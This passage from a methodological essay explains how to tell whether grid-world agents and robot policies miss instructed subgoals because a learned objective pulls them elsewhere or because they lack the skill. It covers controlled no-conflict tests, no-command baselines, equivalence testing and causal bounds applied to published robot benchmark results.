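That only works if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really estimates the chance of winning. A neural network's variables don't come with labels, so Mini and colleagues had to work out which channels tracked the cheese. Internal evidence adds information that the policy lacks, but interpreting it takes further assumptions and tests.

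### What it means to say that the agent could have reached the flag

The assumption about skill concerns an ability, and philosophers have tried for over a century to say what an ability is. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, describes a tradition that explains abilities in terms of what a person would do under a certain condition. In G. E. Moore's 1912 version, a person can do something when she would do it if she chose to. Later writers preferred "if she tried to", partly because people do some things without first choosing to.

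Philosophers have since adapted the idea to machine-learning models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds across test cases when it tries. A model can therefore have an ability without always using it. The account also excludes lucky successes, such as a chatbot told to answer "57" to everything, which gets 23 + 34 right without adding.

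A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't require the model to have a mind. The proposed test checks whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes in the input, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. For example, a model that is adding should give a new answer to "what is 23 + 34?" when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

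The account was developed for language models, but it can also apply to a grid agent that doesn't search for routes or predict what will happen. Imagine that the agent is a lookup table, with one stored move for each combination of its own square, the exit's position and the command. Suppose that it turns into whichever corridor contains the flag, and that repainting the walls makes no difference. Its moves then depend only on what matters for reaching the flag, so it counts as trying to reach it.

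It also handles the original missed flag sensibly. If the agent walks straight to the exit wherever the flag is, its walk isn't directed at the flag, so the evaluator discards the run and draws no conclusion about whether the agent could have reached the flag.

The test is less reliable when an agent is lost. A network in unfamiliar surroundings may well respond to irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, so that its run fails the test for trying. Suppose the agent enters the side corridor 40 times, touches the flag 10 times, and on the other 30 runs takes turns that depend on the wall colour. An evaluator who discards those 30 runs finds that the agent succeeds every time it tries, although it reached the flag in only a quarter of its runs. The account includes a warning against ability claims based on a narrow range of attempts. That warning will often apply to off-path subgoals,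 because an agent that is unable to reach a goal in an unfamiliar place can look as if it isn't trying.

Evaluators also need to specify the conditions they have in mind. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Memorising cards has no normal conditions that would settle whether each of them "can" do it. It is similarly ambiguous whether a robot "can" do a task if it can do it from a fresh start but has to switch to it halfway through another.

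### Agents that would succeed if they tried, but cannot try

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis comes from Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer. In Lehrer's example, as Kittle retells it, Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy. He would succeed if he tried to take a piece, but the aversion makes him unable to try. The conditional is therefore true, yet he seems unable to take one.

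Jaster (2020) uses the clearer case of a patient in a coma in *Agents' Abilities*. We decide what would happen if the patient intended to raise her arm by imagining the most similar situation in which she does intend to. She isn't in a coma in that situation, so her arm goes up. The analysis therefore implies that she can raise her arm, even though the coma has taken that ability away.

An unregistered subgoal leads to the same mistake. Suppose the grid agent's network ignores the row number in the command, so no command ever sends the agent into the side corridor. The agent still walks that corridor well when the exit is at the far end, so it would reach the flag if it were heading for it. An evaluator who relies on that conditional will say the agent could have reached the flag, and will blame the pull of the exit for a failure caused by the ignored row number.

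Jaster points out that a comatose juggler can still juggle in one sense, because she hasn't lost her expertise, but in another sense she plainly can't. Similarly, this agent can walk the route, but it can't reach the flag when the only thing directing it there is a command that has no effect on its network.

Larry is a less straightforward match. His aversion pulls him away from the candy, as the exit pulls the grid agent away from the flag. If "could" means what an agent would do if nothing pulled it elsewhere, Larry could take the candy, and his case is closer to refusal. That definition is useful for deciding whether to fix the agent's skill or its objective. But someone who only wants to know whether the agent will ever touch the flag in normal use might reasonably say that it can't.

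The natural repair is to add that the agent must also be able to try. Jaster objects that being able to try is itself an ability, so the definition is either circular or needs a further ability at every stage. Kittle thinks the problem is especially serious for versions based on trying, because trying to do something is simply acting, so asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. He also rejects a version that requires an action the agent could reasonably decide on, because Larry might not know about his phobia and might decide to take a candy but still be unable to try.

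This circularity is a bigger problem for a definition than for an experiment. An experimenter can change the command, keep the maze the same, and record how much the agent's chance of turning into the side corridor changes, all without a theory of what trying is. The objection does show that one measurement isn't enough, because the experimenter has to find out both whether the command directs the agent towards the flag and whether the agent gets there once something has directed it that way.

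### An agent that only reacts

More basically, the distinction between refusal and inability may not apply to simple agents. A purely reflexive policy goes directly from what it observes to a move, without representing goals or comparing routes. The lookup table is an extreme example. At the mouth of the side corridor, with the flag at the back and the exit to the east, its entry is "go east". Nothing in that entry corresponds to valuing the exit or to not knowing the way to the flag. One could describe the table as a planner combined with a reward, but the theorem guarantees that countless other combinations would fit equally well, and no hidden mechanism makes one of them correct. On this view, there is no fact about whether the table refused to reach the flag or was unable to.

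The doubt is reasonable about wants and beliefs, but refusal and inability in the thin sense require neither. We often ascribe abilities to things that can't try to do anything. Kittle's examples include a lift's ability to carry three thousand pounds, and Jaster's include the ability to digest.

Interventions can also distinguish between reflexive policies. Two lookup tables might both send the agent straight to the exit in the original maze. When the experimenter removes the exit, the first table's entries lead the agent into the side corridor and all the way to the flag. The second table's entries lead it into the corridor and then back and forth between two squares at the second corner. This difference doesn't depend on how we describe the tables, and it affects what a developer needs to change. Both tables need different entries for when the exit is present, but the second also needs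 better entries for the corner.

Refusal and inability are then facts about what the policy does under specified changes, and experimenters can check them without deciding whether the policy has goals.

But this reply works only if some change to the maze removes the pull without removing anything else the agent needs. Suppose a table's entry is "go east" at every junction, whatever the command and wherever the exit is. The experimenter could call this a pull towards the east that always wins, a complete lack of skill at turning, or a failure to register commands. No rearrangement of the maze would favour one description over the others, and for that agent the choice between them has little content.

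## How is a test without conflict built?

To test whether the agent missed the flag because it was drawn to the exit, an experimenter must remove that attraction and keep everything else the same. The experimenter runs the conflict probe, repeats the run with the flag in a no-conflict placement, and compares how often the agent succeeds. A no-conflict placement puts the same subgoal where pursuing it does not set back the learned objective, or where that objective is absent. The second run is a competence check, which is any test, separate from the conflict probe, of whether the agent can reach the subgoal.

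For the grid agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the subgoal. The flag stands ten squares into the side corridor, and the agent gets the same command both times.
2. Fix the start state, including the agent's square, anything it carries in memory, and the random seed.
3. Fix the route, so that the same squares and corners lie between the start and the flag.
4. Fix the time limit, say 60 steps, and count a success as soon as the agent touches the flag, whether or not it later reaches the exit.
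5. Change one thing that removes the conflict.
6. Run both versions many times and compare the success rates.

If the agent touches the flag far more often in the changed version, the conflict was probably preventing successes it was capable of. If it does as badly as before, either something else is causing the failures or the change didn't remove the pull.

Robot researchers already match their runs this way when they study language. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies from 200 simulated start states with the same random seeds each time and changed only the instruction, so any difference between two runs from the same state came from the instruction. Jiang and colleagues matched their runs the same way. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each conflicting task with an executable original in the same scene, although "conflict" there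 means a false premise, such as an instruction that describes objects in positions they aren't in. All three can keep the scene the same because they vary the command. Removing a competing objective is harder, mainly because it usually means changing the scene.

### Four ways to remove the conflict

The simplest change is to delete the exit, much as Fang and colleagues removed the object of a robot's usual task from the scene. But if the agent has learned to seek the east end of the corridor, the conflict remains, as it did when Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from their mazes.

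Deleting the exit can also cause failures, because the agent has never seen a maze without one. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) call a state "unreachable" if no sequence of actions in the training environment could have led to it. They create some of these states by adding or removing an object. They trained an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points for travelling along each segment of a grid for the first time. Filling in one segment before the start put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its total reward fell by a factor of about ten.

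An unfamiliar scene is more likely to hurt the agent's performance than help it, so missing the flag after a deletion is weak evidence that the agent can't reach it, and touching the flag is better evidence that it can. The experimenter can estimate the harm by deleting something the agent has no use for and checking whether success drops. Witty and colleagues also trained fresh agents on each altered version of the game, which helps to show whether that version is harder.

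Alternatively, the experimenter can keep an exit in the maze by moving it to just beyond the flag, as in the earlier example. An agent that heads for the east end will still walk away from both. An agent that heads for the exit will touch the flag even if the command has no effect on it, so this placement tests whether the agent can walk the route, not whether the command affects it. The test may also overstate the agent's skill, because every step towards the flag is now a step towards something it was trained to approach.

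A better design leaves the exit where it is and makes the path to it the same length whether or not the agent visits the flag. Suppose two matching side corridors leave the main corridor at the same junction, one to the north and one to the south, and rejoin it at a second junction further east. The experimenter walls off the main corridor between the two junctions and places the flag in one of the side corridors, so the agent has to take one of them to get past the wall. This works whether the agent's goal is the exit or the east end, because neither has moved.

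The wall still changes the scene, and the agent may prefer one of two equally long routes, for example because it has learned to favor left turns or to stay near the top of the maze. The experimenter can swap the flag between the two sides and average the results. Runs without a command show how large the preference is. If the agent takes each route about half the time in those runs, the placement is close to neutral. If it goes north in 90 runs out of 100, it still prefers the north route.

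The experimenter can also keep the maze unchanged and start the agent off its usual path. If the agent starts behind the flag in a dead-end side corridor, it has to pass the flag to get anywhere, whatever its objective. But it then passes the flag without needing the command, and the test measures the walk out of the corridor instead of the walk in. Starting the agent halfway between the junction and the flag tests the walk in, but only halves the detour, from ten steps each way to five. Starting it at several depths is still useful for finding the corner where it goes wrong.

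Witty and colleagues describe three ways to generate such starts without choosing them by hand. The agent can take a few random actions, begin from a state in a human player's game, or take over partway through another agent's run. Random actions tend to leave the agent near its usual path, so human players and other agents are probably better sources of distant starts. None of these methods reproduces how the agent would get there by itself. An agent with a memory will have no record of turning into the side corridor, and a robot's arm will be where some other policy left it.

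### What the agent does with no command

Suppose that the exit stands just beyond the flag, and an agent told to touch the flag does so in all 100 runs. The agent may be following the command because it is convenient, but if it would also touch the flag 100 times without a command, the result shows only that it can walk there. A success rate therefore needs a no-subgoal baseline, which is how often the agent touches the flag in the same scene when it gets no subgoal.

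In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how high that baseline can be. A robot policy trained on simulated tabletop tasks succeeded 47.8% of the time on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. The same kind of policy trained with the instructions hidden succeeded 44.6% of the time, because the robot could tell from the scene what to do. For example, a can beside an open drawer was enough to indicate that the can should go in the drawer and the drawer should be closed.

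On another benchmark, LIBERO, hiding the instructions made little difference in the three sets of tasks where each scene had a single task. In the set called LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves for several tasks, success fell from 97.4% to 9.8%. Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is what the robot sees. The left side measures how much we can learn about the action from the instruction, or the reverse, in a given scene. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is in that scene. If every scene in the training data has only one instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy can fit the data perfectly without using language. If one scene has ten equally likely tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for that scene.

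Lian and colleagues compared two separately trained policies, so their result shows that robots can do these tasks without instructions, but not that the ordinary policy ignores the instructions it gets. Testing that requires removing the command from the same policy. Jang and colleagues did this with six policies on LIBERO-Goal. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every run, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. An evaluator who assumes that a robot without a command would stand still could easily conclude that the command caused the robot to do a task it would have done anyway.

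The baseline has to count completions of the particular subgoal, though, not of any task. Without an instruction, the policy that completed some task in 94.0% of its runs completed the task the scene was set up for in only 9.0%. Jang and colleagues also gave two of the policies an instruction for a different task in the same scene. The policies completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs, against 3% and 5% from the same start states with no instruction. In these scenes the instruction plainly determined which task the robot did.

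The baseline can reverse how we interpret a success rate. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replaced a policy's instructions with gibberish in scenes whose layout identified the task, and the policy still succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Its success with correct instructions was therefore not evidence that it used them. When they gave it the instruction for another object in view, it completed that task in 0% to 1% of runs.

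"No command" can be implemented in several ways, and the choice sometimes affects what the agent does. Jang and colleagues tried an empty string, "do something" and "xxx". Each policy mostly completed the same default task under all three. But one policy, SmolVLA, touched the stove in 198 of 200 runs with the empty string, while with "do something" it touched nothing in 153 of 200. An empty input may itself be out of distribution if every training run included a command. This is less of a concern for the grid agent, which had no command in many of its training runs.

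### Competence checks in hierarchical agents

Some training methods already include a competence check. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper-level policy picks subgoals and a lower-level policy tries to reach them, so the upper level has to learn which subgoals the lower level can reach.

An early example is the hierarchical actor-critic, which Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. The lower level gets at most H actions to reach each subgoal. If it ends up somewhere else, the training data records the state it reached as if the upper level had chosen that state as the subgoal. This lets the upper level learn while the lower level is still unskilled, but the upper level doesn't learn what happens when it picks a subgoal that is too far away. Levy and colleagues therefore added "subgoal testing". A fraction of the time,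 0.3 in their experiments, the lower level follows its current policy without its usual random exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the upper level receives a penalty of −H.

Without these tests, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. When Levy and colleagues penalised every miss, including those during noisy exploration, the agent also did much worse, probably because the upper levels became too cautious and picked subgoals very close by. Likewise, if the experimenter leaves exploration noise on during a competence check of the grid agent, the noise will cause some of the misses.

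More recent methods use the record of failures to plan routes. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that searches for the shortest path across a map, after multiplying the length of each link between two points by max(1, cρ). Here ρ is the share of attempts that failed around the link's end point, and c is a constant that worked best at 5. With c = 5, a link keeps its length when ρ is 0.1 and doubles in length when ρ is 0.4. The adjustment starts only after a set number of successful visits, so that failures caused by an untrained policy don't count as evidence that a place is dangerous.

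These checks assume that nothing competes with the subgoal, so they don't test for refusal. In Hwang and colleagues' work, the lower-level policy's only reward is a one-point penalty at every step until it reaches its current target. They attribute misses to limited skill, obstacles or distance, which is reasonable for a policy trained that way. They state in the first version of their paper that the method covers only agents whose sole objective is to reach a specified goal. They meant to exclude tasks that need several skills, such as grasping an object and moving it, but the restriction also excludes a lower-level policy that has learned an objective of its own.

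The planner would treat such a policy as incompetent. The unreliable and reluctant versions of the grid agent each touched a flag ten squares into the side corridor 35% of the time. Each failed 65% of the time, so the planner would make the link to that flag 3.25 times as long for either agent. That makes sense for avoiding failed attempts, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to fix.

A reachability check can also pass a subgoal that the agent reaches in the wrong way. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) point out in *A tale of two goals* that a subgoal often specifies only part of the agent's state. A walking humanoid may arrive at the right position in a posture that makes it hard to go on. This hardly matters for the flag, since every way of standing on a square is the same. But if a robot has to pick up a cup and then pour from it, its success rate for picking up the cup may include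 many grasps that make pouring impossible.

### Varying conflict and unfamiliarity separately

Hierarchical checks measure how an agent's success rate falls when subgoals are farther away or on unfamiliar ground, without any conflict. To see what conflict adds, an experimenter can test subgoals with and without conflict, both on nearby, familiar ground and on distant, unfamiliar ground.

Suppose the grid agent knows one kind of side corridor well, because in some training runs a wall blocked the main corridor and it had to go round through a straight side corridor. Other mazes have side corridors with corners and dead ends, which it has hardly ever met. The experimenter uses a pair of straight corridors for the familiar condition and a pair of winding ones for the unfamiliar condition, with the flag ten squares in each time. To remove the conflict, she walls off the main corridor, so that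 both ways round are equally long. To create it, she opens the main corridor, so that going past the flag takes twenty extra steps. These are invented counts of how often the agent touches the flag in 100 runs:

| | No conflict (main corridor closed) | Conflict (main corridor open) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar side corridors | 95 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar side corridors | 50 | 20 |

Across the rows, conflict lowers success by 35 points in familiar corridors and by 30 in unfamiliar ones. Down the columns, unfamiliarity lowers it by 45 points without conflict and by 40 with it, so this agent has both problems. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary test and the off-path probe would have seen success fall from 95 to 20, but couldn't have told how much each problem contributed.

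Even with all four counts, there is no single correct way to divide those 75 points. If we add unfamiliarity first, it accounts for 45 points and conflict for 30. If we add conflict first, it accounts for 35 points and unfamiliarity for 40. The two conflict effects differ by only 5 points, and with 100 runs per cell, that difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so we can't tell whether conflict matters more in one kind of corridor than in the other.

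The experimenter should also run all four cells without a command. Suppose that when the main corridor is closed, the agent touches the flag 50 times in the familiar corridors, because it picks a side at random and always gets through. In the unfamiliar corridors it touches the flag 25 times, because it picks the right side half the time and gets lost on half of those runs. When the main corridor is open, it never touches the flag. The command therefore raises success from 50 to 95 and from 25 to 50 in the cells without conflict, so the agent registers it in both kinds of corridor. If the baseline in the unfamiliar corridors had been 50 instead of 25, the agent's 50 successes with the command would have been no evidence that the command had any effect there.

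If each explanation held completely and on its own, the counts would look like this:

| Explanation | Familiar, no conflict | Familiar, conflict | Unfamiliar, no conflict | Unfamiliar, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | High | Low | High | Low |
| Inability on unfamiliar ground | High | High | Low | Low |
| Unregistered subgoal | About half, as with no command | Near zero, as with no command | About half or less, as with no command | Near zero, as with no command |

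An agent that never registers the command produces a distinctive pattern of results only because it can take either route. If the experimenter had instead moved the exit to just beyond the flag, that agent would succeed in both cells without conflict and fail in both cells with conflict, as a refusing agent would.

Even in the better design, an agent that registers commands only for places it knows can be mistaken for one that gets lost. Both succeed in the familiar cells and do poorly in the unfamiliar rows of the grid. To distinguish them, the experimenter can record which side corridor the agent enters when the main one is closed. A lost agent that registers the command enters the corridor with the flag and goes wrong afterwards, while an agent that ignores the command may enter either corridor.

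### Path length, floors and ceilings

The comparison across a row is fair only if the walk to the flag is equally hard in both cells. Suppose an experimenter puts the flag ten squares into the corridor for the conflict probe but only five squares in for the competence check. The unreliable agent described earlier would then succeed in 35% of the probes and 59% of the checks, and the gap would look like an effect of conflict. The two walks should also have matching corners and dead ends, and the time limit should leave the same amount of spare time in both.

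A test that is too easy can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of its steps right in familiar corridors and 99% in unfamiliar ones. Over five steps it succeeds 99.5% and 95% of the time, and the experimenter may well conclude that unfamiliar corridors don't affect its performance. Over 50 steps the rates are 95% and 61%.

At the other extreme, if an agent touches the flag in only 4 of 100 unfamiliar runs without conflict, its success rate can't fall by more than 4 points when the experimenter adds the conflict. A fall from 4 to 1 is then almost no evidence of whether the pull of the exit is weak or strong. Jang and colleagues had a version of this problem with SmolVLA, which completed a task in only 2.5% of runs without an instruction. It was also the least successful policy with the original instructions, at 75.5%, so they couldn't tell whether it had failed to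 select a task or was worse at finishing tasks.

The usual remedy is to adjust the corridor's length until the agent often, but not always, succeeds when there is no conflict. A finer score also helps. Jang and colleagues sorted runs that completed no task by whether the robot touched something, moved at least 5 cm without touching anything, or stayed put. For the grid agent, the experimenter could record whether it entered the side corridor and how many squares it covered.

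When success rates are low, the size of an effect also depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. In the invented counts, conflict lowers success by fewer percentage points in the unfamiliar corridors than in the familiar ones (30 against 35), but success falls to 40% of its former level in the unfamiliar corridors and only to 63% in the familiar ones. The ratio is the more natural measure if conflict changes how often the agent turns into the corridor but not how reliably it then gets through. Percentage points are easier to read but don't correspond to any particular step in what the agent does.

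### Showing that two success rates are close

Both diagnoses depend on finding that two success rates are about the same. To call a failure inability, the experimenter has to show that the agent succeeds about as often with conflict as without it. To call it refusal, she has to show that, without conflict, the agent succeeds about as often in unfamiliar corridors as in familiar ones.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference, though it is often read that way. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns against this reading and recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything that large. Suppose the agent touches the flag in 50 of 100 runs without conflict and 45 of 100 with it. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 17 points, so conflict could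 still have a sizeable effect.

If the experimenter has decided that differences under 10 points don't matter, she can call the rates equivalent when the whole 90% interval lies between −10 and 10. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which applies the method to medical machine-learning models, notes that this is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range. For two cells with the same true success rate p and a margin of δ, the number of runs needed in each cell is roughly

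n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where 8.56 comes from the 5% level and an 80% chance of correctly declaring the rates equivalent.

| True success rate in both cells | Runs per cell, margin of 10 points | Runs per cell, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 429 | 1,713 |
| 80% | 275 | 1,097 |
| 95% | 82 | 326 |

The 100 runs per cell in the invented example are therefore too few to show equivalence when success rates are in the middle of the range. They are about enough when success rates are near 95%, though the approximation is poor when failures are that rare. Thousands of runs are easy to do in a grid world and in most simulators, but very hard to do on a real robot.

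The experimenter also has to guess p beforehand. *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies* (Cen, Arani and Tang, 2025) simulates the effect of a wrong guess in trials that compare a copy of a biological drug with the original. With a margin of 5 points and an assumed rate of 20%, the chance of showing equivalence fell from 80% to about 70% if the true rate was 25%. Near 50%, an error of that size made almost no difference. When rates were low, testing the difference between the two rates and testing their ratio gave different verdicts in up to a quarter of simulated trials, even with margins set to match. So the experimenter should choose the measure before looking at the data.

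Matching the runs can reduce the number needed. If the experimenter starts both runs in each pair from the same state with the same seed, she can focus on the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose conflict changes the outcome in only 10 of 100 pairs, five in each direction. The 90% interval for the difference in rates is then about 5 points either side of zero, well inside a 10-point margin. Pairing helps less when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Jang and colleagues found that their overall rates were stable across random seeds, but the outcome from a single start state often changed.

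Runs in the same maze also tend to resemble one another, and a policy without randomness does the same thing every time it starts from the same state. Jang and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks first, then start states within them. Drawing conclusions about side corridors in general likewise requires many different mazes, since a thousand runs in one maze mostly show how the agent behaves in that maze.

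## How much of the failure rate does conflict explain?

When Fang and colleagues removed the object of a robot's usual task, the robot followed other instructions more often. Their success rates give a rough estimate of the share of earlier failures that the object had caused, from about an eighth to more than three quarters, depending on the policy and on an assumption that can't be tested with success rates.

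### New instructions in familiar scenes

Each LIBERO scene usually comes with demonstrations of only one or a few tasks, though the robot could do many more things there. Fang and colleagues kept the scenes and wrote 50 new instructions, called LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), that were feasible but had little or no training data in that scene. Instructions in the CF-Spatial suite name objects that were previously background. Those in CF-Object name other objects, those in CF-Long describe longer tasks with new targets, and those in CF-OOD involve objects that were absent from the policy's fine-tuning data. The familiar object stays in view, so each new instruction competes with the task the policy learned in that scene.

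The researchers ran each policy 50 times per instruction and recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the task. They recorded the same two things for the familiar task, even though the robot had not been told to do it. Three of the policies were OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters, and π0 and π0.5, two forerunners of π0.7. These three succeed 94% to 97% of the time on ordinary LIBERO tasks. A fourth, smaller policy, X-VLA, served as an extra check.

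| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the instructed task | Completes the familiar task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

These averages hide large differences between suites. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the CF-Long runs and none of the CF-Object runs.

Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. On LIBERO-Goal none got much above 10%, similar to the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions. The policies that did best without language also most often completed the familiar task against instructions, which makes sense if the scene alone is enough to trigger the learned behaviour. π0's low figure is harder to interpret, since an empty instruction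 may itself have disrupted the policy.

### Taking the familiar object away

For a suite called CF-Focused, Fang and colleagues repeated the CF-Spatial instructions in the same scenes with the training-task object removed.

| Policy | Touches the named object, familiar object present | Touches it, familiar object removed | Completes the task, familiar object present | Completes it, familiar object removed |
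|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Average success doubled, but failures fell by only a quarter, from 80% of runs to 60%. The doubling therefore doesn't show that conflict caused half the failures, and even attributing a quarter of them to conflict requires an assumption about which runs changed.

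### What two success rates can show

Let p₀ be the success rate without conflict and p₁ the rate with it. Suppose every run has two versions, identical except for the conflict. We want to know what share of the runs that fail with conflict would have succeeded without it.

Call the fraction of all runs that succeed only without conflict a. Runs that fail with conflict make up 1 − p₁ of the total, so the share we want is a/(1 − p₁). The two success rates don't determine a, but they do limit it. The runs that succeed without conflict consist of a plus the runs that succeed either way, and the latter can't exceed p₁, so a is at least p₀ − p₁. It also can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. Dividing by 1 − p₁ gives

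max(0, (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁)) ≤ share ≤ min(1, p₀/(1 − p₁))

In 1,000 runs of π0.5 with the familiar object present, 244 would succeed and 756 would fail. Without the object, 544 would succeed. If those 544 include all of the original 244, removing the object turns 300 of the 756 failures (40%) into successes. At the other extreme, if they include none of the original 244, all 544 come from former failures, and the share is 72%.

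In the theory of causation, this quantity is called the "probability of necessity". Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some exposure, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether a patient's disease is due to a chemical. If we treat conflict as the exposure and failure as the disease, Tian and Pearl's limits are the two given above. Their result requires that nothing else influences both the exposure and the outcome. An experimenter meets that requirement by deciding which runs contain the conflict and changing nothing else.

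Tian and Pearl also prove that these limits are the tightest possible from the two rates alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, a 2026 paper, narrows such limits by also using what is known about the causal structure.

The lower limit is exact, so a equals p₀ − p₁, if no run would succeed with the conflict and fail without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is plausible for the grid agent, which gains nothing from an exit that draws it away from the flag. It is less safe for a robot, because removing an object makes the scene less familiar and may cause some runs to fail. If it does, the true share is above the lower limit.

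| Policy | Failures that would have been successes without the familiar object | Failures that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40% to 72% | 28% to 60% |
| π0 | 25% to 78% | 22% to 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13% to 15% | 85% to 87% |

OpenVLA-OFT's range is narrow because it almost never succeeded when the familiar object was present. As long as p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1, the range is p₁/(1 − p₁) wide, which is about 1 percentage point for OpenVLA-OFT and 52 for π0. So the estimate is most precise when the agent nearly always fails the conflict probe.

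According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity must then be above one half. The familiar object doesn't meet that standard for any of the three policies. π0.5 comes closest, failing 1.66 times as often when the object is present. From the failure rates with and without the object, we can't tell whether it more likely than not caused a particular failure by π0.5 or π0, but we can rule this out for OpenVLA-OFT.

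Sampling error widens these ranges. If we treat the 750 runs in each suite as independent, π0.5's lower limit is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The runs come from only 15 instructions, so the uncertainty about other instructions is larger.

Results for each task can narrow the range. Suppose half of π0.5's runs came from easy tasks, where removing the object raised its success rate from 48.8% to 100%, and half came from hard tasks, where removing it raised the rate from 0% to 8.8%. The averages would still be 24.4% and 54.4%. But every failure on the easy tasks would have been a success without the object, and so would 8.8% of the failures on the hard tasks, since all of those runs failed with the object present. The share of failures that conflict explains would then have only one possible value, about 40%.

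Simulated agents allow a more direct method than is possible in medicine. An experimenter can run matched pairs and count how many change from failure to success, though some of the changes are due to chance if the policy's actions are random.

### Skill at the familiar task

Skill at the default behaviour is poor evidence of skill at the subgoal, even when both use the same arm in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the familiar task in 80.7% of its CF-Spatial runs, although the instruction asked for something else. With the familiar object gone, it completed the instructed task only 14.4% of the time. π0 completed the familiar task in just 19.1% of runs, but completed the instructed one in 51.1% once the object was gone. An evaluator who saw only how smoothly OpenVLA-OFT reached, grasped and placed objects in the first set of runs might well conclude that it could have done the instructed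 task too.

This doesn't prove that OpenVLA-OFT lacked the movements, since it may not have registered the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that the same type of policy ignored swapped instructions when the layout identified the task, but followed them on 97% of trials in a scene where only language identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene showed the same split. A network can evidently use language in one scene and ignore it in another, and removing an object from the table may not change that. The 85% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures that would have happened anyway could therefore be a mix of inability and unregistered instructions.

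### Choosing a target and carrying out the task

Touching the named object mainly shows which target the robot chose, while completing the task also requires the ability to carry it out. Without the familiar object, π0 and π0.5 had similar success rates but failed at different points. π0 touched the named object in 92.7% of runs and completed the task in 51.1%, so most of its failures came after contact. π0.5 touched the object in 68.5% of runs and completed the task in 54.4%, so most of its failures came before contact. More practice at grasping and placing might help π0 a lot and π0.5 less.

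The share of failures due to conflict also depends on whether we measure contact or task completion. The same limits, applied to contact, imply that π0 would have touched the named object in at least 75% of the runs where it missed it, if the familiar object had been absent. The figure is at least 48% for π0.5 and between 27% and 34% for OpenVLA-OFT. The familiar object therefore accounts for most of π0's wrong choices of target, but possibly for only a quarter of its failures to complete the task.

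Other studies find that policies fail both at approaching the correct object and at completing the task once they have. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, tested policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment. A fine-tuned π0 did so in 84.5% of runs but completed only 30.4%. Many of these scenes contained little besides the objects the task needed, so the policy often had nothing else to choose. When the researchers added distractors that took common sense to rule out, the rate of approaching the correct object fell to 38.9%.

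Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) found the reverse in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. They trained the small policy SmolVLA to pick up one of five named objects, with each object appearing in only three of five regions of the table. In familiar combinations of object and region, the arm ended within 5 cm of the named object in every run and grasped some object in 57%. In new combinations, it ended near the named object in 2% and still grasped something in 31%. Grasping got worse, but target choice failed almost completely. They conclude more broadly that skill holds up better than target choice, but this conclusion is weaker for objects scattered over the whole table, where SmolVLA grasped anything in only 12% of runs.

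Completion rates among runs in which the policy goes for the target can help show whether it lacked the skill. When Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 for a new object in a familiar scene, it went for that object in only 13.0% of simulated trials and completed the task in 11.5%, so it succeeded in nearly nine out of ten trials in which it went for the new object. That was at least as high as its rate with the familiar object. The comparison overstates the policy's skill with the new object if it mostly chose that object when it was easy to pick up.

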